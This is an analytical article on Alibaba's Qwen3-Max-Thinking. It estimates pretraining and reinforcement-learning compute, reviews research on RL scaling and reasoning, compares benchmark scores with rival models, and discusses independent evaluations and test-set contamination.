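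The range straddles 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

Qwen3-Max therefore took roughly two to four times as much pretraining computation as Qwen3-235B-A22B, although it has more than four times as many parameters. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its estimates for leading American models are much higher, at 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5.0 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, but it labels both speculative too. When developers disclose too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI sometimes infers computation from benchmark scores. In its own checks, that method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

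DeepSeek's figures help convert the total into chip time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says pretraining took 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens on Nvidia's H800 chips (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so each chip performed about 340 trillion useful operations per second. At that speed, Qwen3-Max's pretraining would have taken 7 to 16 million GPU hours, or about one to two months on 10,000 chips. Alibaba has not disclosed which chips it used, so its actual figure could be quite different.

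### What "substantial" reinforcement learning would require

A token costs more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining because the model has to write it first. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2 FLOP per active parameter. Training on it takes the usual 6, for a total of 8. The ratio of the two phases is then:

reinforcement learning / pretraining = (8 × N × T) / (6 × N × D) = 4/3 × T/D

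N is the number of active parameters, T the number of generated tokens and D the number of pretraining tokens. N cancels out, so calculating the ratio doesn't require knowing the model's size. For reinforcement learning to equal 10 percent of pretraining, T would have to be 7.5 percent of 36 trillion, or 2.7 trillion tokens, which is 90 million answers of 30,000 tokens each. At 1,024 answers per update, which the Qwen team used in most of its December 2025 tests, that would take about 88,000 updates.

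| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining FLOP | Generated tokens | Answers of 30,000 tokens | Updates of 1,024 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27 billion | 900,000 | 880 |
| 1% | 270 billion | 9 million | 8,800 |
| 10% | 2.7 trillion | 90 million | 88,000 |
| 100% | 27 trillion | 900 million | 880,000 |

Some methods process each finished answer once more before training, to calculate how likely the old model was to write it. This raises the computation per token from 8 to 10 floating-point operations per parameter. If every attempt at a question gets the same score, the developer can skip the training step and use computation only for generation.

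Attention also takes a much larger share of the computation in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. In an answer of 30,000 tokens, the average token has 15,000 before it. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, attention to those tokens would take about 46 billion FLOP per forward pass, slightly more than the computation with the parameters. Ten percent of the pretraining computation would then be enough to generate about 1.5 trillion tokens instead of 2.7 trillion. The correction would probably be smaller for Qwen3-Max, because a model with more active parameters uses a smaller share of its computation for attention.

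The team would have needed to make one update every two minutes to fit 88,000 into the four months between Alibaba Cloud's September 2025 announcement and the date of the released snapshot. But a 30,000-token answer takes ten minutes to generate at an assumed 50 tokens per second. Reinforcement learning on this scale was therefore feasible only if the team used larger updates, made several updates per batch of answers, or kept generating answers while it trained. If it split batches of 8,192 answers into eight updates, it would have needed a new batch only every 16 minutes. The later updates in each batch would then have trained on answers from an outdated version of the model, which makes training less stable. That may be one reason the team studied this problem closely in 2025.

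### Why the share of chip time is larger

Chips do far fewer useful operations per second when a model generates text than when it trains on text. During training, the whole text already exists, so a chip can load a parameter from memory once and use it on thousands of tokens. During generation, the model adds one token at a time to each answer, so the chip can use a loaded parameter on at most one token from each answer in progress. As a result, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Some chips also sit idle at the end of a batch while the longest answers finish, and adding more chips does not shorten that wait.

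*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their maximum speed in pretraining. For reinforcement learning, the assumed range is 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. If pretraining runs at 25 percent and reinforcement learning at 10 percent, a reinforcement learning run with a tenth of pretraining's FLOP takes a quarter as much chip time as pretraining. If reinforcement learning runs at 5 percent, it takes half as much.

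The Qwen team's December tests fit the lower end of these assumptions. They took 5 to 6 GPU hours per update on a model with 3 billion active parameters. Zheng and colleagues don't give the GPU type or the average answer length. If the team used H800s and the answers averaged half the permitted length, the GPUs ran at about 2 percent of their maximum speed by the 8-FLOP rule, or about 4 percent with attention included.

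If reinforcement learning used 10 percent as much computation as Epoch AI estimates for pretraining, it would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 5 to 10 percent of an H800's maximum speed, that is roughly 4 to 8 million GPU hours, or four months on about 1,400 to 2,900 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048, so a large cloud company could plausibly have set aside this many. To use as much computation as pretraining in the same four months, Alibaba would have needed ten times as many chips or much better efficiency.

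Alibaba Cloud's phrase "substantial computational resources" could refer to FLOP, chip time or money, and could include experiments and failed runs. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up about 10 percent of research and development spending on computation at OpenAI, 12 percent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23 percent at its competitor MiniMax. The Qwen team's December experiments alone took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours and did not directly produce a flagship model.

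### How other runs compare

Earlier reinforcement-learning runs used far less computation than pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 2.66 million GPU hours for pretraining and 5,000 for all its post-training, less than 0.2 percent as much. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released the following month, used 100,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75 percent of its pretraining time. These are shares of GPU time, so the shares of FLOP were probably lower.

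The reasoning stage for Qwen3-235B-A22B in spring 2025 was also short, with 3,995 problems and 170 training steps. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says only that the batches were large and that the model made many attempts at each problem. If each step used 8,192 answers of 30,000 tokens, a generous assumption, the run would have generated 42 billion tokens and used about 0.15 percent as much computation as pretraining. If Alibaba used ten times as much for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, it could have called the amount substantial, even though it would still have been under 2 percent of pretraining.

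A much larger run would also need many more problems. With sixteen attempts per problem, generating 90 million answers would mean going through the 3,995 problems about 1,400 times. The model would learn to solve most of them reliably long before the end of the run and then gain nothing more from them. Alibaba would have needed hundreds of thousands of problems to use each one only about ten times.

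Khatri and colleagues report that computation for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. A developer competing with these companies in late 2025 had good reason to use far more than the Qwen team had used in the spring. A figure of about 1 to 10 percent of pretraining FLOP would be consistent with Alibaba's description, with the four months and with a cluster of a few thousand chips, but this evidence is not enough to determine the figure.

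### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues studied how scores rise with computation, in experiments that took over 400,000 GPU hours. They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter dense model on mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems from the same collection that they had held back. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

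R is the share of attempts that are correct after an amount of computation C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the computation at which R is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20 percent and has a ceiling of 60 percent, with C_mid at 5,000 GPU hours and B at 1. It reaches 40 percent after 5,000 hours, 47 percent after 10,000, 52 percent after 20,000 and 56 percent after 40,000. Each doubling takes twice as many additional GPU hours as the one before and adds fewer percentage points.

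The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours of their largest run, and the model's performance stayed close to the prediction up to 100,000. They could therefore use short runs to tell which changes raised the performance ceiling and which only helped the model approach it faster.

Model size had a large effect on the performance ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. Raising the maximum length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling, as did larger batches. If the same holds at a trillion parameters, size and reinforcement learning increased each other's effect in Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so its gains can't be divided into a fixed number of points from each.

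The Qwen team's GSPO algorithm had a much higher ceiling than DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of the researchers' starting recipe from 52 to 61 percent. But when they combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most versions ended near the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they reached it. Even DAPO eventually did about as well when the rest of the recipe was sound. The amount of computation is therefore a poor measure of what a developer gained, because an inefficient recipe can use far more to reach the same score.

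Some runs show no ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which every doubling of computation adds the same number of points. In April 2026, Meta reported that training scores for its Muse Spark model followed the simpler pattern. Such a trend can last for a while, but it must eventually end because scores cannot exceed 100 percent.

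Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps and fitted both curves, which were often almost identical to each other. They then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. A run on mathematics alone kept closer to the steady trend, while one on mathematics and code leveled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics tests but much less so for code and planning. A developer may therefore be unable to tell from the first half of a run whether gains are about to slow, especially on tasks unlike the training problems.

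### Does it add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Higher scores after reinforcement learning have two possible explanations. The model may have learned to solve problems that it could not solve before, or it may succeed more often on problems that it could already solve occasionally. To separate the two, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. If it has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is:

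1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will almost certainly solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If the trained model solves it every time, its score on a single attempt rises from 0.5 to 100 percent, but the set of problems it can solve in 1,024 attempts has not grown.

The dispute began in 2025. As Cheng and colleagues summarize it, Yue, Chen and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems than their base models when both had a few attempts, but fewer when both had many. Training seemed to have made the models more reliable but able to solve a narrower range of problems. The *ProRL* paper reported the opposite after training a model for longer, which led it to solution strategies that the base model had not shown. Khatri and colleagues describe that run as about 2,000 updates and 16,000 GPU hours on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

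A third paper, by Wen, Liu and colleagues, showed that the comparison can change if researchers check the reasoning as well as the final answer. One reason is that a model can reach the right answer by luck. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random 1,024 times per problem would get at least one correct answer on 64 percent of problems. Counting only final answers can therefore overstate the range of problems an untrained model can solve.

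Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in their own tests with up to 1,024 attempts. Usually, and especially in mathematics, the trained model did better than the base model on one attempt but worse on 1,024. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent on 1,024. On a set of programming problems, whether the number solved within 1,024 attempts rose or fell depended on whether the model was trained on mathematics alone or on mathematics and code.

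The researchers also compared how the base and trained models solved 240 problems, using sixteen answers from each model per problem. The average number of different approaches per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. However, 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear among the base model's sixteen. In one programming problem, all sixteen of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while eleven of the trained model's answers used a faster search through sorted lists.

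Those approaches may not have been new, since a model that uses a method 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not using it in sixteen answers. Cheng and colleagues argue that changes in how often a model uses each existing strategy can explain both the gains and the losses in range. If the only method that works for a problem has a probability of one in 10,000, the model has a 10 percent chance of finding it in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the probability to one in 500, the chance becomes 87 percent. The problem then appears newly solvable, though the model could have solved it before. If training suppresses the method because it did not help on the training problems, the model stops solving the problem.

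This reconciles most of the evidence, but it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning never creates a new strategy. The mathematical argument assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can show only that the results can be explained without new ones. Cheng and colleagues' runs were also far smaller than a 10 percent run on Qwen3-Max would have been.

The distinction matters little to users of a model that gives one answer, because they have no way to pick the one correct solution out of a thousand attempts. It matters more in Alibaba's heavy mode, which draws on several attempts and could do worse if they all follow the same approach. Greater reliability can also let a model complete long tasks that it previously could not. If its success rate per step rose from 98 to 99.5 percent, its chance of finishing a 50-step task without a mistake would rise from 36 to 78 percent.

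## What the test scores show about size and training

In January 2026, Alibaba Cloud compared Qwen3-Max-Thinking with four rivals on 19 benchmarks and called its performance comparable to that of leading models. The model had the highest score on four: C-Eval, a mathematics contest from November 2025, Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and Arena-Hard v2. It beat DeepSeek V3.2 on every benchmark except MMLU-Redux and Vita Bench.

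Qwen3-Max-Thinking did less well against the three American models, losing to each more often than it won. Where Alibaba gives both scores, it was ahead of GPT-5.2-Thinking on 7 of 18 benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 7 of 17 and Gemini 3 Pro on 8 of 19. It is still fair to call the models "comparable".

### Science, mathematics, coding and long texts

These are the scores for reasoning and long texts, without tools:

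| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | GPT-5.2-Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 87.4 | 92.4 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 82.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 30.2 | 35.5 | 30.8 | 37.5 | 25.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 85.9 | 87.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 80.8 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | Competition mathematics | 98.0 | 99.4 | – | 97.5 | 92.5 |
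| HMMT, November 2025 | Competition mathematics | 94.7 | – | – | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| IMOAnswerBench | Olympiad problems with short answers | 83.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 78.3 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 68.7 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 65.0 |

Qwen3-Max-Thinking did best in mathematics. It solved nearly all the problems in the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a contest for school students, but its rivals did too, so the contest is a poor way to rank them. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so the model's half-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro in February's contest is a small fraction of one problem. Its first place in November's contest was partly due to missing scores. When Alibaba Cloud added them in February 2026, GPT-5.2 had a perfect 100, which left Qwen3-Max-Thinking with the top score on three of the 19 benchmarks.

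The model was further behind in science. The usual version of GPQA has 198 questions, so the model got about ten fewer right than GPT-5.2-Thinking and about one more than Claude Opus 4.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has over 2,000 questions, the 7.3-point gap to Gemini 3 Pro is too large to be due to chance.

It also came fourth of five on AA-LCR, a long-text test, although Alibaba's engineers had been able to train the base model on passages of a million tokens. Training on long passages lets a model accept a long document, but connecting facts from different parts of the document is a separate skill. On LongBench v2, which also tests long texts, Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 60.6 in February's comparison, ahead of GPT-5.2 (54.5) but behind Claude Opus 4.5 (64.4) and Gemini 3 Pro (68.2).

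### Heavy mode

The scores above are for one answer per question. Alibaba also reports higher scores for heavy mode, which uses the same model parameters but more computation per question.

The simplest way to do this is parallel sampling, in which the model attempts the question several times separately and a program combines the results, for instance by taking the most common answer. If a model is right 60 percent of the time, at least three of five independent attempts will be right 68 percent of the time. If it is right only 40 percent of the time, that figure falls to 32 percent. Voting therefore helps most on questions the model usually gets right. Real attempts are not fully independent, because they come from the same model and tend to share its mistakes. Past a certain number, more attempts mostly repeat the same reasoning.

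Heavy mode makes fewer attempts at once and uses the saved computation for further rounds. After each round, the model extracts the main lessons from its attempts, a step Alibaba calls "take-experience". The next round starts from those lessons, so the model can work on what is still uncertain instead of deriving the same conclusions again. With sixteen attempts in total, for example, it might make four in each of four rounds. If the first four agreed on one case of a proof and disagreed on another, the second round could treat the first case as settled.

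Carrying forward lessons instead of full attempts also saves space. Eight attempts of 30,000 tokens each would nearly fill the model's 262,000-token context, while eight summaries of 1,000 tokens each would take up only 8,000.

Alibaba Cloud gives scores for all three methods:

| Benchmark | One answer | Parallel sampling | Several rounds | Best rival, ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 87.4 | 90.3 | 92.8 | GPT-5.2-Thinking, 92.4 |
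| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.2 | 34.1 | 36.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 37.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 91.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, 90.7 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 83.9 | 89.5 | 91.5 | GPT-5.2-Thinking, 86.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 49.8 | 55.8 | 58.3 | Gemini 3 Pro, 45.8 |

Parallel sampling added 2.1 to 6.0 points, and working in rounds added another 2.0 to 3.4. Together they moved the model from behind the best rival to ahead of it on GPQA, LiveCodeBench and IMOAnswerBench. But the rivals' scores come from Alibaba's ordinary comparison, and those models may not have had the extra computation that Qwen3-Max-Thinking had, so the results are evidence that the method works rather than that the model was better trained.

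Alibaba says the rounds have "roughly the same token consumption" as parallel sampling, but both use far more tokens than a single answer. If the parallel baseline made sixteen attempts, heavy mode would use about sixteen times as many tokens as the ordinary mode. Alibaba has not disclosed the number of attempts or rounds, so it is unknown how many more tokens heavy mode used to gain the extra points.

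Rounds also take longer because they have to run one after another. Four rounds of ten-minute attempts take at least forty minutes, while sixteen parallel attempts could finish in ten. A wrong lesson from the first round can also mislead every later attempt, whereas parallel attempts make their errors separately. The higher scores suggest that such errors were less common than useful lessons on these tests, most of which have short, definite answers.

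In September 2025, Alibaba Cloud reported perfect scores on AIME 25 and HMMT, which also depended on parallel attempts and a code interpreter. Alibaba lists the finished model's 98.0 on the February HMMT contest among the single-answer scores, so it is not a decline from the earlier 100 and is probably more informative.

Even a single answer can use more or less computation. In Artificial Analysis's tests, the finished model wrote almost three times as many tokens as the November preview and scored 26 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, double the preview's score. Some of that gain came from reasoning for longer, but a model has to learn to use the extra length well, which reinforcement learning teaches. The effects of longer reasoning and training therefore overlap here, unlike in heavy mode.

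### More training at the same size

To find out what the trillion parameters contributed, one can start with a Qwen model that improved without growing. Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-A22B in April 2025 and an updated version that always reasons before answering, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, in July. Both have 235 billion parameters, and according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens, the same total as Qwen3-Max. Qwen's model card for the July version lists the two side by side, and Alibaba later published scores for Qwen3-Max-Thinking on many of the same tests:

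| Benchmark | April 2025, 235 billion | July 2025, 235 billion | January 2026, over 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 92.7 | 93.8 | 92.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.8 | 84.4 | 85.7 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in many fields) | 60.7 | 64.9 | 67.3 |
| GPQA | 71.1 | 81.1 | 87.4 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 62.5 | 83.9 | 98.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.8 | 18.2 | 30.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 55.7 | 74.1 | 85.9 |
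| IFEval | 83.4 | 87.8 | 93.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 61.5 | 79.7 | 90.2 |

On GPQA, HMMT and LiveCodeBench, about 60 percent of the improvement between April and January came by July, with no increase in model size. Three months of further training added 10 points on GPQA and 21 on HMMT, so large gains in reasoning didn't require a larger model.

Size may not explain all of the remaining 40 percent, because Alibaba also had six more months to improve its training. On MMLU-Redux, the trillion-parameter model scored one point lower than the July version.

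On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, only about a third of the improvement came by July. The exam tests specialized knowledge as well as reasoning, so extra parameters could plausibly help.

Some of the comparisons are less exact than the table suggests. The July card's LiveCodeBench v6 scores cover only problems from February to May 2025, and Alibaba didn't specify in its January post which problems it used. The card's scores on Humanity's Last Exam cover only the questions without images. Qwen also gave the July model up to 81,920 tokens per answer on the hardest tests, and warned that it reasons for longer than its predecessor. It can natively process 262,144 tokens, up from 32,768, so the team probably also trained it further on long texts.

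Epoch AI's tests offer a different view, because they include Qwen3-Max from September 2025, before Alibaba released a thinking mode for it. The larger model answered without reasoning first, and the July version of the smaller one reasoned:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-Max, no thinking mode | Qwen3-235B-A22B, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 49% | 40% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 80% |
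| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 73% | 87% |
| Fiction.liveBench (questions about long stories) | 67% | 75% |
| Overall capability index | 142 | 143 |

The larger model recalled more facts but was worse at solving problems, as one would expect if parameters mainly store knowledge and reasoning training mainly improves its use. The factual result is particularly good evidence that size helps recall, because reasoning usually helps too and only the smaller model used it. This is consistent with Qwen3-Max-Thinking's poor score of −34 on AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers, so a model that recalls more facts than its predecessor can still score badly if it too often gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

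Newer or better training text could also explain the difference in factual recall, because Alibaba has not said that both models were trained on the same 36 trillion tokens.

### A smaller model catches up

Alibaba says that Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, matches the much larger Qwen3-Max. Alibaba Cloud claims only that Qwen3.5 matches Qwen3-Max-Base, the model before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The accompanying table of base models leaves out Qwen3-Max-Base, so nobody outside the company can check this narrower claim.

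The finished models are easier to compare. On the 40 language benchmarks in Alibaba's February table, Qwen3.5 scored higher on 28, Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored higher on 9, and they tied on 3. "Matches" is, if anything, too modest for the smaller model. But the results differ by subject:

- Qwen3-Max-Thinking won all five tests of competition mathematics and programming, by 2.0 to 3.2 points. It scored 98.0 on the February HMMT contest, for example, and Qwen3.5 scored 94.8.
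- Qwen3.5 won all eight multilingual tests, by 1.3 to 8.6 points.
- Qwen3.5 also won nearly all the agent tests, some of them by 20 points or more.

The multilingual results are probably due to the training text. Alibaba expanded its coverage from 119 languages and dialects to 201 for Qwen3.5. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 78.5 on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro. The July 2025 model scored higher, at 81.0, with 235 billion parameters, less than a quarter as many.

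Alibaba published two figures comparing Qwen3.5's speed with Qwen3-Max's. The Decoder reported the larger one, 19 times as fast, which applies only to very long texts. With 32,000 tokens of context, the figure is 8.6 times. Qwen3.5's fewer active parameters explain only part of the speedup. If Qwen3-Max has between 40 and 94 billion active parameters, as its likely design suggests, Qwen3.5 has between a half and a fifth as many.

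Most of the remaining speed advantage probably comes from the attention layers. A standard attention layer does more work as the text gets longer. Qwen3.5 replaces many of these layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which compress the earlier text into a fixed-size summary and keep updating it. That explains why its advantage more than doubles on long texts. Qwen3.5 can also predict several tokens at once. It is 3.5 to 7.2 times faster than Qwen3-235B-A22B too, although that model has only 1.3 times as many active parameters. The speed figures are good evidence of a more efficient design, but they are weak evidence of how well Alibaba used a trillion parameters.

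If the claim about Qwen3-Max-Base is accurate, though, it allows a rough estimate of how much size added before reinforcement learning. Qwen3.5's base model scored 76.0 on MMLU-Pro, 58.0 on SuperGPQA and 74.1 on MATH, compared with 67.7, 42.8 and 71.8 for the base model of Qwen3-235B-A22B. If Qwen3-Max-Base scored about the same as Qwen3.5's base model, it beat the smaller Qwen3 model by roughly 8, 15 and 2 points, with four times as many parameters and the same number of training tokens.

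Most of that advantage was gone by the end of post-training. Qwen3-Max-Thinking led the July version of the smaller model by only 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 2.4 on SuperGPQA. Reasoning may have let the smaller model work out answers that the larger one could recall. This calculation depends on the word "matches", which Alibaba could be using loosely for an average over tests on which the two models differed widely.

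More parameters alone do not guarantee higher scores. In the same table, the base model of Kimi K2, another trillion-parameter model, scored 87.4 on MMLU and 71.5 on MATH, nearly the same as Qwen3-235B-A22B's 87.3 and 71.8. Kimi K2 is over four times as large but was trained on less than half as many tokens.

### Why the comparisons don't separate size from reinforcement learning

Every available comparison changes at least two things at once:

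| Comparison | Parameters | Pretraining | Later training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, April to July 2025 | Same | Same total, probably plus some long texts | More | Longer reasoning |
| July model to Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Over four times as many | Same total, possibly different text | Different, amount unknown | Unknown |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, preview to release | Same | Probably the same | More | Nearly three times as many tokens |
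| Qwen3-Max-Thinking to Qwen3.5 | Less than half as many | New text and architecture | Many more environments | Unknown |

A proper test would compare a small model and a large one, trained on the same text, before and after the same reinforcement learning. Even then, there might be no single answer to how much of the gain came from size. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the small model from 40 to 60 points and the large one from 50 to 80. Size is worth 10 points before that training and 20 after it, so it could be credited with either 10 or 20 of the 40 points between the weakest model and the strongest. Khatri and colleagues' experiments suggest that this happens in practice, since their larger model gained more from the same amount of reinforcement learning.

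Alibaba could answer much of the question without training anything new if it published scores for Qwen3-Max-Base and for checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning run. For now, the preview is the closest thing to such a checkpoint.

### Independent tests

Artificial Analysis combines its results into an Intelligence Index. In January 2026 it gave Qwen3-Max-Thinking 40 points, the November preview 32 and the July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B-A22B 29. The preview has more than four times as many parameters as Qwen3-235B-A22B but scored only three points higher, and the training that followed the preview added eight points.

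This is the best independent evidence that later training mattered more than size, but it probably understates the value of size because the preview came from partway through training, while the smaller model was finished. A large model with little reinforcement learning may have high potential that only further training brings out.

The index also ranked Qwen3-Max-Thinking lower among its rivals than Alibaba's table had. DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 both scored 42, and Kimi K2.5 scored 47. Qwen3-Max-Thinking beat DeepSeek on 17 of the 19 tests in Alibaba's comparison, but those tests didn't cover some of the Qwen model's weaknesses. It scored 11 points below DeepSeek on AA-Omniscience. On GDPval-AA, where models prepare presentations and analyses like those of office workers, it was rated 1,170 and DeepSeek 1,186. The two were about equal, since those ratings imply that a judge comparing their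 answers would prefer DeepSeek's 52 percent of the time. Kimi K2.5 was clearly ahead at 1,316, which implies that a judge would prefer its answers to Qwen3-Max-Thinking's about 70 percent of the time.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis measured 26 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking and 22 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. Alibaba reported higher scores for both models, 30.2 and 25.1 percent, which suggests that the testing conditions differed, not that Alibaba favored its own model.

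Vals AI's *Qwen 3 Max Thinking* (2026) contradicts Alibaba's results more directly. It reports that the model did worse than the earlier Qwen3-Max on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, whereas Alibaba reports a rise from 69.6 to 75.3 on SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI attributes the difference to the new reasoning mode. A limit of 32,000 output tokens could also have cut off some long attempts, and the two companies may have used different test harnesses. But if the result is right, the gains from reinforcement learning for reasoning did not carry over reliably to work on real software. Vals AI also found large gains in finance, where the model came second on the CorpFin benchmark and improved by 10 percent on a test of financial agents.

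Intelligence Index scores can be compared only within the same version of the index. According to VentureBeat, the top models scored 73 before Artificial Analysis replaced the tests in January 2026 and 50 or below afterward. The firm had found that leading models did too well on the old tests for the scores to tell them apart. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score of 40 comes from the new, harder version.

Its score later fell again, to an estimated 21 points in Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Qwen3 Max Thinking*, still above the median of 12 for models in its price range. Version 5.0.1 of the index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, gives about 60 percent of the weight to tasks in which a model edits software, types commands or works with business files and applications. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had been weak at long tasks of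 this kind, so the newer tests lowered its score even though the model had not become worse.

### Test questions in the training text

Benchmark scores can also rise because the training data included the questions, which researchers call contamination. It is hard to avoid when training on trillions of tokens of web text, because people post test questions and solutions online.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found clear signs of memorization in the generation before Qwen3. They gave models the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems, and asked them to continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6 percent of the time and correctly answered 53.6 percent of the incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On AIME 2024, the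 Qwen model completed 20 percent of the problems exactly.

The model completed no problems from AIME 2025 or from a newer collection published in May 2025, after the model's release. It could not have memorized those problems, so the contrast supports contamination over a general skill at guessing how mathematics problems end.

The same team showed how contamination can distort reinforcement learning experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, giving each answer a 50% chance of a point whether or not it was correct. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose noticeably. The model could already achieve much of that gain with a different prompt format, and the researchers attribute the rest mainly to retrieving memorized answers.

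They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains, but correct rewards did, and the trained model eventually did better than the original model's best of sixteen attempts. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning, but old benchmarks measure the improvement poorly.

Evidence on Qwen3 is weaker. Wu and colleagues report similar memorization in the Qwen3 series. Other researchers have used CoDeC, which puts other questions from a benchmark before each one it tests. These related examples normally help a model predict the question's text, but if the model has memorized the question, they tend to lower the probability it assigns to that text. The score is the percentage of questions for which the probability falls.

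*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), which introduced the method, treats a score above 80 as a sign that a model trained directly on the benchmark. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking came close to 80 on MATH-500. This could mean that some of the questions leaked into its training data, or that it trained extensively on similar ones.

In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 45.9 on MATH and 28.2 on GSM8K, but zero on newly generated problems. Pythia-1.4B, whose training text predates both benchmarks, scored 14.9 on MATH and 1.3 on GSM8K. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored higher than Qwen3-4B on both, at 51.2 and 34.9, so the problem is not limited to Alibaba's models.

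Close paraphrases of test questions may matter as well as exact copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contains text that works much like extra samples from well-known reasoning benchmarks. Filters that look for identical wording would miss this text. Some of the synthetic text in the earlier Qwen3 corpus could easily resemble test questions.

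None of these studies tested Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The older tests in Alibaba's table, such as GPQA and the MMLU variants, are the most likely to have been in its training data, because their questions had long been public. The best check is a test that did not exist when Alibaba finished the model. Students took the 2026 AIME in February, after the January snapshot. Alibaba Cloud reports that the model scored 93.3 on it, or 28 of 30 problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had the same score, GPT-5.2 had 96.7 and Gemini 3 Pro had 90.6.

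That is lower than the model's 98.0 on the February 2025 HMMT contest, but Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by even more, so the newer problems may just have been harder. Contamination may have added a few points to some of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's scores, but its ability in competition mathematics was real.

### How later Qwen models compare

By late 2026 Qwen3-Max-Thinking was well behind Alibaba's newest models. Qwen3.8-Max, released on 2 August, has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, it was the first Max model with downloadable weights, though the downloadable version handles only text and lacks the full million-token context. It scored 58 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, 11 points above Qwen3.7-Max and two below Kimi K3. These scores can't be compared with Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 40 from January because the tests had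 changed.

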